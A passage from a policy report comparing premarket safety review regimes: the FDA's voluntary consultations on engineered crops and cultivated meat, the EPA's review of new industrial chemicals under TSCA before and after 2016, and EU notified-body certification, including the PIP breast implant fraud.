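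The developer assesses the new protein separately. It checks whether the protein's structure resembles that of known allergens, then mixes the protein with a stomach enzyme to see how quickly it breaks down, because many food allergens resist digestion. Neither test can prove that a protein people have never eaten will not cause allergies, so the developer has to judge the risk from several results together.

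The comparison can detect only differences in what the developer measures. An inserted gene may land inside one of the plant's own genes and switch it off or change how active it is. The resulting tomato might have the same sugar, vitamins and main toxin as its parent but more of some other toxin that nobody measured. One experimental tomato, engineered to ripen slowly, unexpectedly contained more lycopene, a red pigment, though the increase may have been good for people.

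Soil and weather also affect a crop's composition, so averaging results from several farms can hide a difference that appears only in some conditions. The comparison is also less informative when the developer intended the crop to differ from its parent. The FDA's *Recently Published Biotechnology Consultations* includes canola that makes new fatty acids and rice that makes a precursor of vitamin A. Reviewers already know that such a food differs from its parent, so they have to ask whether the difference matters.

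The FDA defends the method on the grounds that conventional breeding also causes unexpected changes, and that breeders have a good record of finding them. They test a new variety for years at many sites and discard plants with undesirable traits. This is a real safeguard, but it is better at catching stunted plants than slightly toxic ones that grow well.

### Why nearly every developer takes part

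The seed association says about 200 consultations have been completed and believes that nearly all engineered food crops sold in the United States have been through one. The FDA's file numbers had reached 202 by June 2025, but five of the last 49 are missing from its list of completed consultations, so the exact total is probably a little lower.

Consultation is cheap compared with the rest of a crop's development. In its *Guidance on Consultation Procedures* (2011), the FDA estimated that a final submission takes 150 hours to prepare, or about $15,000 at the hourly cost it assumed. This excludes the cost of the tests, which the agency expects developers to run anyway. By comparison, the Breakthrough Institute's *USDA Regulations Stifle Innovation* reports that the four largest biotech companies spent an average of $115 million to develop a new engineered trait and get it authorised in several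 countries. The delay from consultation probably costs a developer more than preparing the submission.

In return, the developer gets a letter that it can show to customers. Grain traders and food manufacturers do not want to find out after the harvest that the FDA objects to a crop. The FDA told the White House budget office that consultation supports companies' business interests by improving public and customer confidence. A letter also has some influence abroad, where many importing countries require their own approvals. Traders mix grain from many farms, so a crop that one large importer has not yet accepted can disrupt exports of the whole harvest. *Policy Options for Modernizing Plant Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, covers the problem of countries approving crops at different times.

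Liability gives companies another reason to consult the FDA. The letter does not protect a developer from lawsuits, but a company that skipped a step nearly all its competitors take would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful. The FDA can also declare a substance in the crop an unapproved food additive, and a developer would rather learn of that risk before farmers plant the seed.

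These pressures work well on large companies that will need the FDA again. By 2011, at least 25 companies and universities had completed just over 80 consultations, and most of the companies were multinationals. The FDA received only 13 final submissions from 2008 to 2010, so a small team could read them all. Engineered crops were also hard to keep secret, because many developers needed permission from the Department of Agriculture for field trials, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to register any crop that made its own pesticide. Voluntary consultation would be much weaker if there were hundreds of developers, if their customers did not care about the letter, or if the FDA lacked the staff or legal power to act against a company that did not consult it.

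### What the FDA's files contained

Developers do not always give the FDA the data it asks for, even though nearly all of them participate in consultations. The best evidence comes from *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, a 2003 review by Gurian-Sherman, a former EPA scientist at the Center for Science in the Public Interest. It examined 14 of the 53 consultations that the FDA had completed between 1994 and 2001. The FDA had asked for more data in six of them, and in three of those six the developer did not provide it.

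One of the three involved a Monsanto maize called MON 809. When the FDA asked for data on the leaves and stalks, which farmers feed to cattle, the company had none because it had not analysed them. The agency then limited its "no further questions" response to the grain. In the second, FDA staff said that nutritional data on the green parts of an insect-resistant maize would be "helpful". The developer sent figures for protein and argued that a plant with poor nutritional value would also grow badly, but gave no evidence for this. The FDA closed the consultation even though its veterinary staff still thought further analysis would strengthen the case. In the third, the FDA asked a developer to add minimum and maximum values to its composition data, and the company replied that this would not make the data significantly more useful.

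The reviewer chose the 14 files, and the six requests in them are too few to show how often developers refuse. All three refusals concerned nutritional composition, not a suspected toxin or allergen. But the refusals show that a company could decline to provide data and still get a letter, because the FDA could not require the data unless it treated the crop as a food additive.

Gurian-Sherman also found mistakes that the FDA appeared to have missed. The developer of an engineered tomato and an engineered melon claimed that people were already exposed to the new protein, because a virus that makes it lives in the human gut and in drinking water. The papers it cited did not report finding the virus or the protein in either place. Testing for natural toxins was inconsistent too. Of three tomato submissions, only one covered all three toxins that Gurian-Sherman looked for. Two of four maize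 submissions included measurements of phytate, which reduces mineral absorption.

None of this showed that a crop was harmful, and Gurian-Sherman concluded that those on sale appeared to be safe. He was worried about future crops with more complicated changes, and recommended that these require compulsory approval and full data instead of summaries.

*A "Moderate" Prohibition*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, dismissed the review as part of an activist campaign to block crop biotechnology. The industry association BIO (2017) later told the FDA that consultation had worked well for nearly 30 years, and asked for more streamlined reviews. The FDA had already defended the procedure before the review appeared. In its 1997 guidance, it acknowledged that its evaluation was limited, and reported that outside food-safety experts had considered the procedure in 1994 and found it appropriate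 for the kinds of crop then in development. The experts' finding supports the FDA's handling of the early maize and soybeans, but is a weaker answer to Gurian-Sherman's concern about later crops.

### The court case and the abandoned rule

A coalition that included scientists and religious leaders had already sued the FDA, challenging the 1992 policy and its application to 36 foods. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the agency on every count.

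The FDA won partly because its policy committed it to very little. The plaintiffs argued that the agency should have invited public comment before adopting the policy, as it must for a binding rule. Judge Kollar-Kotelly held that the policy only created a presumption of safety, which the FDA could abandon for any particular crop. The plaintiffs also wanted an environmental review. The judge held that the law requires one when an agency takes a significant action, such as issuing a permit, but the FDA had only announced that it did not expect to regulate.

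The plaintiffs' best scientific evidence came from within the FDA. Some agency scientists had argued for review before sale, and the head of a toxicology group had warned that engineered plants could contain high levels of toxins. Their dissent seemed to matter because GRAS status depends on agreement among experts. But Kollar-Kotelly held that objections from lower-level staff did not invalidate the agency's conclusion, and she refused to consider statements by outside scientists that the FDA did not have in 1992. She deferred to the agency's reading of the law and its technical judgement, and did not decide whether engineered foods were safe. *Loper Bright* has since ended such deference on questions of law.

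A few months later, the FDA (2001) proposed to make notification compulsory. Developers would have had to send the agency their safety information at least 120 days before selling an engineered food, but they still would not have needed approval. Gurian-Sherman thought the rule would ensure the FDA saw every crop and give the public access to the summaries, but would not make the reviews more thorough. The FDA never adopted the rule. The agency still describes consultation as voluntary in its *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, but notes that developers "routinely participate". A compulsory notice would therefore have brought in few extra crops, though it would have given the FDA a clear rule to enforce against any developer that did not take part.

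### A lighter route for genome-edited plants

Genome editing lets developers change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving any foreign gene in the finished crop. In February 2024, the FDA (2024) issued guidance confirming that the 1992 policy covered genome-edited plants and offering developers a voluntary premarket meeting as a simpler alternative to consultation.

The FDA still recommends a full consultation if an edit makes one of the plant's proteins resemble a known allergen, appreciably raises the level of a harmful substance, changes the food's nutritional value, alters how people use the food, or adds genes. Otherwise, the developer can request a meeting. According to the seed association's guide, the meeting usually lasts 90 minutes. The developer presents slides explaining why it expects no safety problem and answers questions, and so far the FDA has not asked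 developers to generate new data. The FDA then writes an internal memo and adds the crop to a public list, but does not send a letter.

The FDA warns in the list, *Premarket Meetings Regarding Food from Genome Edited Plants*, that a meeting is not an evaluation like the one in a consultation. The first entry is for milder-tasting mustard greens from the company Pairwise, which met the agency in August 2024. The Breakthrough Institute counted six products that had used the new route and thought the route was helping smaller developers bring a wider range of crops to market. The route saves time because it leaves the initial safety judgement to the developer, which has to decide that its crop has none of the features that call for a consultation. The FDA may disagree at the meeting and recommend a consultation, but the developer is free to ignore the recommendation.

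### StarLink

Formal approval can also fail, as it did with StarLink, a maize that produced its own insecticide and so needed a licence from the EPA as well as any consultation with the FDA. The insecticidal protein resisted breakdown in simulated stomach fluid, which raised the possibility of allergic reactions. In 1998 the EPA approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food.

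To meet that condition, farmers, truckers and grain elevator operators had to keep StarLink apart from identical-looking maize, and farmers also had to stop its pollen from reaching neighbouring fields. They failed, and in September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found traces of StarLink in taco shells. CBS News reported that Kraft Foods had recalled the shells nationwide. StarLink's maker soon gave up the crop's registration, and the EPA decided to stop approving engineered crops for animal feed alone. By 2003 nobody had shown that the StarLink protein had caused an allergic reaction.

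The EPA had identified the possible hazard, demanded evidence and refused to approve the risky use. It erred by approving another use that nobody could keep separate from the forbidden one. It also had few ways to notice when that separation failed. CSPI complained in 2003 that federal agencies did virtually no testing or monitoring of engineered crops after they reached the market, and called the discovery of StarLink extremely lucky.

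A developer had faced a similar choice a few years earlier and abandoned its crop. It had put a Brazil-nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed, then learned that the resulting protein was an allergen. The FDA (2023) recalled in a letter to plant developers that the company stopped work because it could not be sure of keeping the beans out of human food. The agency urged anyone planning to put allergens into crops to consider whether they could keep the harvest separate from the farm to the consumer, and to reconsider the product if they could not.

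### Cultivated meat

The FDA has since used the same kind of letter for cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells in tanks. In November 2022 it told UPSIDE Foods that it had no further questions at that time about the company's conclusion that its cultivated chicken was safe to eat. GOOD Meat received a similar letter for its chicken in March 2023. The reviewers considered where the cells came from, how they changed as they multiplied, what the companies fed the cells and how they prevented contamination.

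Neither company could sell its chicken with the FDA's letter alone, because the Department of Agriculture, which regulates poultry, also had to approve the labels and grant the factories inspection. It did so in June 2023. The department does not regulate most seafood, so Wildtype needed no further federal permission for its cultivated salmon after the FDA finished its consultation in 2025, and a restaurant in Oregon began serving the fish. States can still ban the sale of such products, as Florida and Alabama did with cultivated meat in 2024, after the FDA had sent both of the chicken letters.

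## New industrial chemicals: from silence as clearance to a required decision

The FDA's crop consultation is voluntary, but since 1979 the EPA has had to review new industrial chemicals, such as solvents, dyes and plastics ingredients, before companies can manufacture them. Until 2016, a company could go ahead if the EPA did nothing. Congress then required the EPA to make a decision before manufacturing could begin, so the agency has now reviewed new chemicals under both rules.

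### Ninety days' notice

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. It covers most chemicals other than foods, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides, which have their own laws. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the original system worked. At least 90 days before making a new chemical, a company had to send the EPA a *premanufacture notice*. The notice identified the chemical and described how it would be made and used, how much the company expected to produce and who might come into contact with it. The company also had to submit any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests.

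The EPA could use the 90 days to restrict the chemical or try to block it. If the EPA took no action, the company could start production when the time ran out. The company needed no letter, and the EPA did not have to reach any conclusion about safety. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency "dropped" about 80% of notices from review and let the chemicals go to market.

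### Evidence of risk before tests

Suppose a company wanted to sell a new solvent whose long-term effects nobody had studied. The EPA could write a rule that required tests, or it could restrict or bar the solvent until the company supplied the results. In addition to a lack of data, either step required the EPA to find that the solvent might present an unreasonable risk, or that the company would produce a lot of it and substantial amounts would reach people or the environment. If the company planned to make only a little, the EPA needed evidence of risk, and the best evidence would have come from the tests it was trying to obtain. GAO described this problem to Congress in testimony in 2009.

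Companies had good reasons not to test voluntarily. Tests could take over a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies also had to give the EPA any results they held, and a worrying result could give the agency the evidence it needed to restrict the chemical. The EPA told GAO in 2005 that most notices contained no test data, and that only about 15% contained health or safety data. GAO noted in a separate report that Canada did require companies to submit certain test data.

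The EPA partly got around the problem by predicting a chemical's toxicity from its structure. Reviewers looked for already tested chemicals with similar molecules. If the solvent resembled a known carcinogen, the EPA could find, without any tests on the solvent itself, that it might be dangerous. In a 2001 study of polymers by the paint maker PPG, these predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for effects on algae growth. EPA officials believed, from limited checks, that false alarms were more common than missed dangers. But the method depended on having a similar chemical to compare, so it was least reliable for substances unlike anything already tested.

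### What the early reviews achieved

The EPA could still act on new chemicals under this system. By June 2005 companies had submitted 32,000 for review, and GAO found that some action had been taken to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of them, or about 11%. The EPA had issued orders for over 1,200, requiring, for example, workplace precautions or toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume. For about 570, it had made rules requiring companies to notify it again before putting the chemical to a significant new use.

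Companies had withdrawn their notices for over 1,600 more chemicals, sometimes after officials said they planned to impose controls. Withdrawal kept a chemical off the market because a company could not manufacture it without a notice, whereas an ingredient maker that withdraws a GRAS notice can keep selling. EPA officials said companies often gave up when the agency asked for tests and the chemical's commercial prospects were uncertain. Some of the abandoned chemicals may have been dangerous, while others may not have been worth the cost of testing.

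The reviews had less effect once production began. A company that had forecast a small volume for one factory process could later make far more and sell it for other purposes, unless the EPA had issued an order or a new-use rule. It was also hard for the EPA to correct a mistake it had made by letting the 90 days expire. To restrict a chemical already in use, it had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. By 2005 it had used this power on only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, most recently in 1990.

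### The 2016 amendment

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which amended TSCA in June 2016, requires the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before manufacture begins. Congress had made a similar change to drug law in 1962. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings.

| The EPA's finding | What follows |
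| --- | --- |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start production |
| There is not enough information to judge | The EPA issues an order restricting the chemical, or barring it until the company supplies tests |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk | The same |
| Production will be substantial, and so will release or exposure | The EPA issues an order restricting the chemical |
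| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA restricts or prohibits it |

According to EPA's *Chemicals Determined Not Likely to Present an Unreasonable Risk*, the company can begin as soon as it receives a "not likely" finding, even if the review period has not ended. If the EPA has made no finding by the deadline, the company has to wait. The system is therefore a form of licensing, although the company still files a "notice" rather than an application.

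The amendment also made missing information a sufficient ground for an order. Previously, the EPA also had to find possible risk or substantial exposure. But companies still do not have to test every new chemical before they notify the EPA, and the agency still relies on predictions. It published its first four findings under the new law in July 2016, all of them "not likely". Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases First Determinations for New Chemicals under New TSCA* (2016) notes that all four were based on predictions from chemical structure and data from similar chemicals.

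### More restrictions, and large swings

The EPA publishes the outcomes by fiscal year, which begins in October. The table leaves out the partial years at either end.

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Barred, at least until tested | Withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 485 | 80 | 271 | 6 | 128 |
| 2018 | 262 | 42 | 151 | 0 | 69 |
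| 2019 | 402 | 267 | 79 | 2 | 54 |
| 2020 | 319 | 177 | 92 | 1 | 49 |
| 2021 | 184 | 79 | 53 | 4 | 48 |
| 2022 | 147 | 34 | 83 | 0 | 30 |
| 2023 | 145 | 20 | 86 | 0 | 39 |
| 2024 | 216 | 40 | 132 | 10 | 34 |

From June 2016 to April 2025 the EPA completed 2,267 reviews. It restricted or barred the chemical in 45% of them, and companies withdrew their submissions in another 21%. Together these outcomes made up about two-thirds of reviews, compared with the 11% that GAO counted in 2005.

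The new default is not the only possible cause of the increase, because Congress changed the grounds for an order at the same time. The mix of chemicals may have changed too, since companies submitted 450 notices in fiscal 2017 but only about 200 a year from 2019, when the EPA began charging much higher fees. If companies stopped submitting chemicals with poor commercial prospects, the remaining ones could have been more or less risky than before. The two counts also differ slightly, because GAO treated a new-use rule as an action, while the EPA's "without restrictions" column includes some chemicals with such a rule. Neither count measures harm, and nobody knows how many of the restricted chemicals would have injured anyone, or how many of those dropped before 2016 did.

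The table is better evidence of how much discretion remains after the default has changed. The EPA allowed 16% of chemicals without restrictions in fiscal 2018, 66% in 2019 and only 14% in 2023, all under the same statute. Changes of president do not fully explain this, because the sharp rise came in the middle of Donald Trump's first term and the low share under Joe Biden persisted into Trump's second. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that by late June 2026 the EPA had made only 13 "not likely" findings that year, and that every other completed review had found possible risk.

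Some of the swing may reflect which legal tool the EPA used. If a company's proposed use looks safe but other uses might not be, the EPA can issue an order to the company, which counts as a restriction. It can instead find the proposed use acceptable and address the other uses in a separate new-use rule, which does not count as one.

### Longer waits

Missed EPA deadlines didn't hold up a chemical under the old law, but now each one delays a company. The review period is still 90 days. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* explains that the law allows up to 180 days in all, and that the agency often gets the applicant's permission to take longer. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that in the new system's first years, from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically finished within the initial 90 days less than 10% of the time.

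The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counted 453 new chemicals under review in mid-2026. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. Some of the delay comes from the companies. In April 2025 the EPA had 427 notices open, but 136 of them were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) draws on interviews with representatives of 19 manufacturers that had recently submitted notices. Sixteen described delays, eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, and ten said it had affected their company financially. Six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without review. If a new solvent is safer than the one it would replace, a slow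 review prolongs exposure to the more dangerous one. GAO chose the companies at random within set categories, but the group was too small to represent all applicants, and the auditors did not verify the companies' accounts of their losses.

### Too few reviewers or poor management

The EPA used to make a formal finding on about a fifth of notices, so the amendment increased the number of required findings roughly fivefold. The agency's Office of Inspector General reported in 2023 that the division reviewing new chemicals had too few people to meet the deadlines or finish its guidance. The EPA had also collected less in fees than it had projected.

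GAO put more emphasis on management. Its 2025 audit found that the division did not follow seven of thirteen recommended practices for managing a federal programme, including several on gathering and using evidence about its own performance. E&E News' *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* described this as siding with the manufacturers. The EPA accepted the recommendations, but Michal Freedhoff, then head of its chemicals office, replied that even "robust strategic plans" would be useless without the resources to carry them out, as Manufacturing Dive reported. Both explanations could be true, and GAO itself had blamed gaps in workforce planning two years earlier. They make it hard to tell how long reviews under the same law would take at a well-staffed, well-run agency.

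Deadlines also put pressure on the reviewers. Complaints to the EPA OIG's hotline alleged that managers had pushed staff to focus on deadlines instead of potential risks. The OIG found no evidence that the division had explicitly made the 90-day limit a performance standard for employees. Managers could still have applied informal pressure, but the complaints alone do not show how common such pressure was or whether it led to the clearance of any dangerous chemical.

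### Faster reviews, lawsuits and bills

The EPA has made the most progress on a lighter review for chemicals made in small amounts. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption from the full review. The EPA may grant the exemption if it determines that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and it is supposed to review each application within 30 days. In August 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it had increased the number of risk assessments it completed for these applications from 15 to 53 a month and cut the number of overdue applications by more than 23%.

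The number of notices and exemption applications under EPA review has barely changed, from 564 in April 2025 to 571 in June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's figure for the later date. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell found that the EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before (its count differs from the EPA's). Newer submissions may be moving faster. The 18 notices that the EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025 took less than six months on average, but counting only those notices necessarily leaves out the slow cases.

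In December 2024 the EPA amended its rules for notices and exemptions. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond thought the amendments might reduce delays. An environmental group, Alaska Community Action on Toxics, challenged them in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which scheduled argument for August 2026.

Opponents can also challenge individual findings in court. In March 2024 another appeals court threw out nine of the ten orders by which the EPA had barred chemicals that fiscal year. In August 2026 two advocacy groups sued over the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). When the EPA cleared a chemical by letting 90 days pass, critics had no formal finding to challenge.

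Congress has been considering further changes to the law because the EPA's authority to collect fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Early in the year, Republicans on the responsible House and Senate committees circulated drafts to renew the fees and significantly change other parts of the law. By late June nobody had introduced either draft as a bill, and Democrats had shown little enthusiasm for either. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, warning that doing so could harm children, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

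Congress then extended the fees separately, in a stopgap spending law signed on 2 September (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The EPA's budget request for fiscal 2027 would still cut the equivalent of 61.2 full-time staff from its work under the chemicals law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections (Aidala, 2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*), so any rewrite of the law in the next Congress will need their support.

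## European product certification by notified bodies

The European Union leaves many product approvals to private firms, rather than to government scientists like those who clear new chemicals at the EPA. The maker of a pacemaker, lift or gas boiler must get a certificate from an inspection company, which it chooses and pays, before selling the product. EU law calls these companies *notified bodies* because the country that designates one must notify the European Commission and the other member states.

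### How a product gets the CE mark

A manufacturer that puts the letters "CE" on a toy or a boiler is declaring that the product meets EU law. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, lists machinery, electrical equipment, medical equipment, toys and drones among the goods that carry the mark. The system dates from 1985. Before then, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each kind of product, and negotiations could take years. The Commission's manual, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), calls this method the "Old Approach".

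Under the newer approach, the law states only *essential requirements*, for example that a toy for small children must not have parts they could choke on. At the Commission's request, a European standards body writes a *harmonised standard* that gives the details, such as how hard a tester must pull on a teddy bear's eye. Manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways, but most follow the standard because the law then presumes that their product meets the requirements the standard covers.

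Manufacturers certify most products themselves. The manufacturer assesses the risks, runs tests, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must keep records, and national authorities can demand the file and order an unsafe product off the market, but they don't see it before the product goes on sale.

Riskier products need a certificate from a notified body. A hip implant needs one, for example, while the maker of an ordinary wheelchair certifies it alone. The requirement can also depend on harmonised standards. A toy maker can certify its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the hazards, but otherwise it must go to a notified body.

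The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the procedure for implants under the EU's 1993 medical device law in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). A member state may designate an organisation as a notified body only if the organisation is independent, has enough scientific staff and carries liability insurance. A manufacturer can apply to any body designated for its type of device. The notified body visits the factory and audits the manufacturer's *quality system*, its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting the device. For the highest-risk devices, it also examines a file on the design. It then issues a certificate, which lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU, and returns periodically to check that the manufacturer still follows its procedures. If the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements and does not correct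 the problem, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate and inform its national authority.

National authorities designate notified bodies, supervise them and can withdraw their designation. The authorities do not normally repeat a notified body's assessment of a product.

Unlike one of the FDA's "no questions" letters, a certificate records the notified body's decision that a product meets the law, and a hip implant cannot go on sale without one. But the notified body earns its income from the companies it judges, and a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one.

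### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and later renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the implants' design in March 2004. The design file named a silicone gel from the supplier NuSil.

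By then PIP had been using another gel for more than a year. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes what criminal investigators found. From October 2002, PIP filled implants with an unapproved gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. It deleted its purchases of unapproved materials from its computer records, and employees hid the gel when they learned auditors were coming.

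However, PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases, which fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. An auditor who compared purchases with production would have had to ask what was in the implants.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The French courts heard a somewhat different account, in which auditors checked the purchasing department from November 2004 but missed the discrepancy. *Prothèses PIP*, an article in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, counts 13 checks between 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

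Reports of ruptured implants increased at the end of 2009. In March 2010 inspectors from the French health products agency visited PIP and discovered the substitution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and TÜV suspended the company's certificates. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have them removed as a precaution. Another *Prothèses PIP* article in the same newspaper cites the French agency's count of more than 7,500 ruptures and gives estimates of 30,000 women with PIP implants in France and 300,000 worldwide, though some reports put the worldwide total at 400,000. More than 18,000 French women had theirs removed. A criminal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

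A state licensing authority might also have approved the original design and then missed the fraud. The United States refused to authorise these implants in May 2000, but PIP had not yet changed the gel, so the refusal is not evidence that American reviewers would have caught the substitution. Nobody told TÜV about the refusal.

### Whether the certifier must compensate patients

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The lower German courts rejected the claim. They held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing.

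Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the 1993 law required. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*, the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But they had to be alert, and if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to do their job. The court also ruled that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to each country's law to decide when a careless body must compensate them. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

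This left a gap, because a notified body had to investigate when it saw warning signs but would see few if it looked at very little. The French courts narrowed the gap by treating PIP's purchasing figures, which the auditors could have read, as a warning sign in themselves.

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable over PIP breast implants in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned the appeal decision in October 2018, as Medical Xpress (2018) reported. In February 2021 the Aix court, ruling on other claims, held TÜV liable. The court's press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), states that it accepted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed advance payments of €3,000 each, a total of about €40 million. The court rejected the claims of another 6,205 women because their papers did not establish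 that they had the implant model TÜV had certified. A Paris court also held TÜV liable in May 2021, but only from September 2006 onwards, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

TÜV appealed, arguing that comparing gel with implants was difficult because auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, including seven other silicone gels from the same supplier, then allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV also pointed out that PIP's rupture rate, at about 0.04%, had been no higher than other manufacturers' until late 2009. But TÜV's auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties.

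The official summary of a companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), is harsher, describing how auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary played down the problems they recorded, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew closer to the company over time. The Cour de cassation sent the remaining questions, including the period for which TÜV had to pay, to an appeal court in Lyon because the lower courts' dates contradicted their own findings. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that the Cour de cassation confirmed in two further rulings in 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

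TÜV has consistently replied that PIP deceived it too. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it points out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud and argues that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. That was a fair description of the usual practice, though most women with an implant probably assumed that somebody had checked what was in it. The PIP case alarmed regulators because this practice was normal.

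### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012 undercover reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how easily a manufacturer could find a lenient certifier. They posed as representatives of a Chinese company and invented an all-metal hip implant, closely based on one that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide. According to Medindia, their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

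Undercover reporters took a fake hip to 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies for medical devices, in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says that notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave provisional approval. One representative told the reporters that the representative's side was the manufacturer's, not the patients'. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes the investigators discussing certification in an office block in Seoul.

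No notified body issued a final certificate. A spokesman for SGS, one of the companies involved, said its technical review would have found the problem and stopped the implant, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The reporters did not take the process far enough to test this. But a manufacturer needs only one certificate to sell throughout the EU, so a careless notified body can let through a device that more careful ones would reject. Food companies that hire their own expert panels can also choose their reviewers, but a panel's conclusion lacks the legal force of a certificate.

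### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

The Commission responded in 2013 with a recommendation on how notified bodies should carry out audits, including unannounced ones. In 2017, Parliament and the member states passed the Medical Device Regulation and a parallel regulation for diagnostic tests. Every notified body had to apply again for designation, and experts from the Commission and other countries now join the national authority in assessing it. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year and make at least one unannounced visit every five years, when they must test samples or check how the product is made. As a rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body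 refused.

These rules target the methods PIP used. Auditors might have found the drums of unapproved gel on a surprise visit, and new auditors might have been less forgiving. But one unannounced visit in five years still leaves a dishonest manufacturer plenty of time to cheat, and manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

The stricter rules also reduced the number of certifiers. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' trade association, records only 18 designated under the new rules in 2020 and 42 in 2023. By February 2026 there were 52 for medical devices, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed all of them for the Commission. Meanwhile, demand grew because devices already on sale needed new certificates and some products needed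 a notified body for the first time. The consultancy Emergo by UL estimates that about 90% of the diagnostic test makers that used to certify themselves now need a notified body.

| Medical devices, up to 28 February 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Applications to notified bodies | 31,902 |
| of which changes to existing certificates | 9,724 |
| Signed agreements between manufacturer and notified body | 20,698 |
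| Certificates issued | about 18,000 |
| Applications refused | 989 |

Waiting times are more informative than the gap between applications and certificates, because some manufacturers withdrew and one application can lead to several certificates. Most applicants get a signed agreement within two months. Of the notified bodies that had certified a quality system, 62% said certification usually took a further 13 to 18 months. Where the product also needed a certificate, 51% gave the same range and 41% said it took longer.

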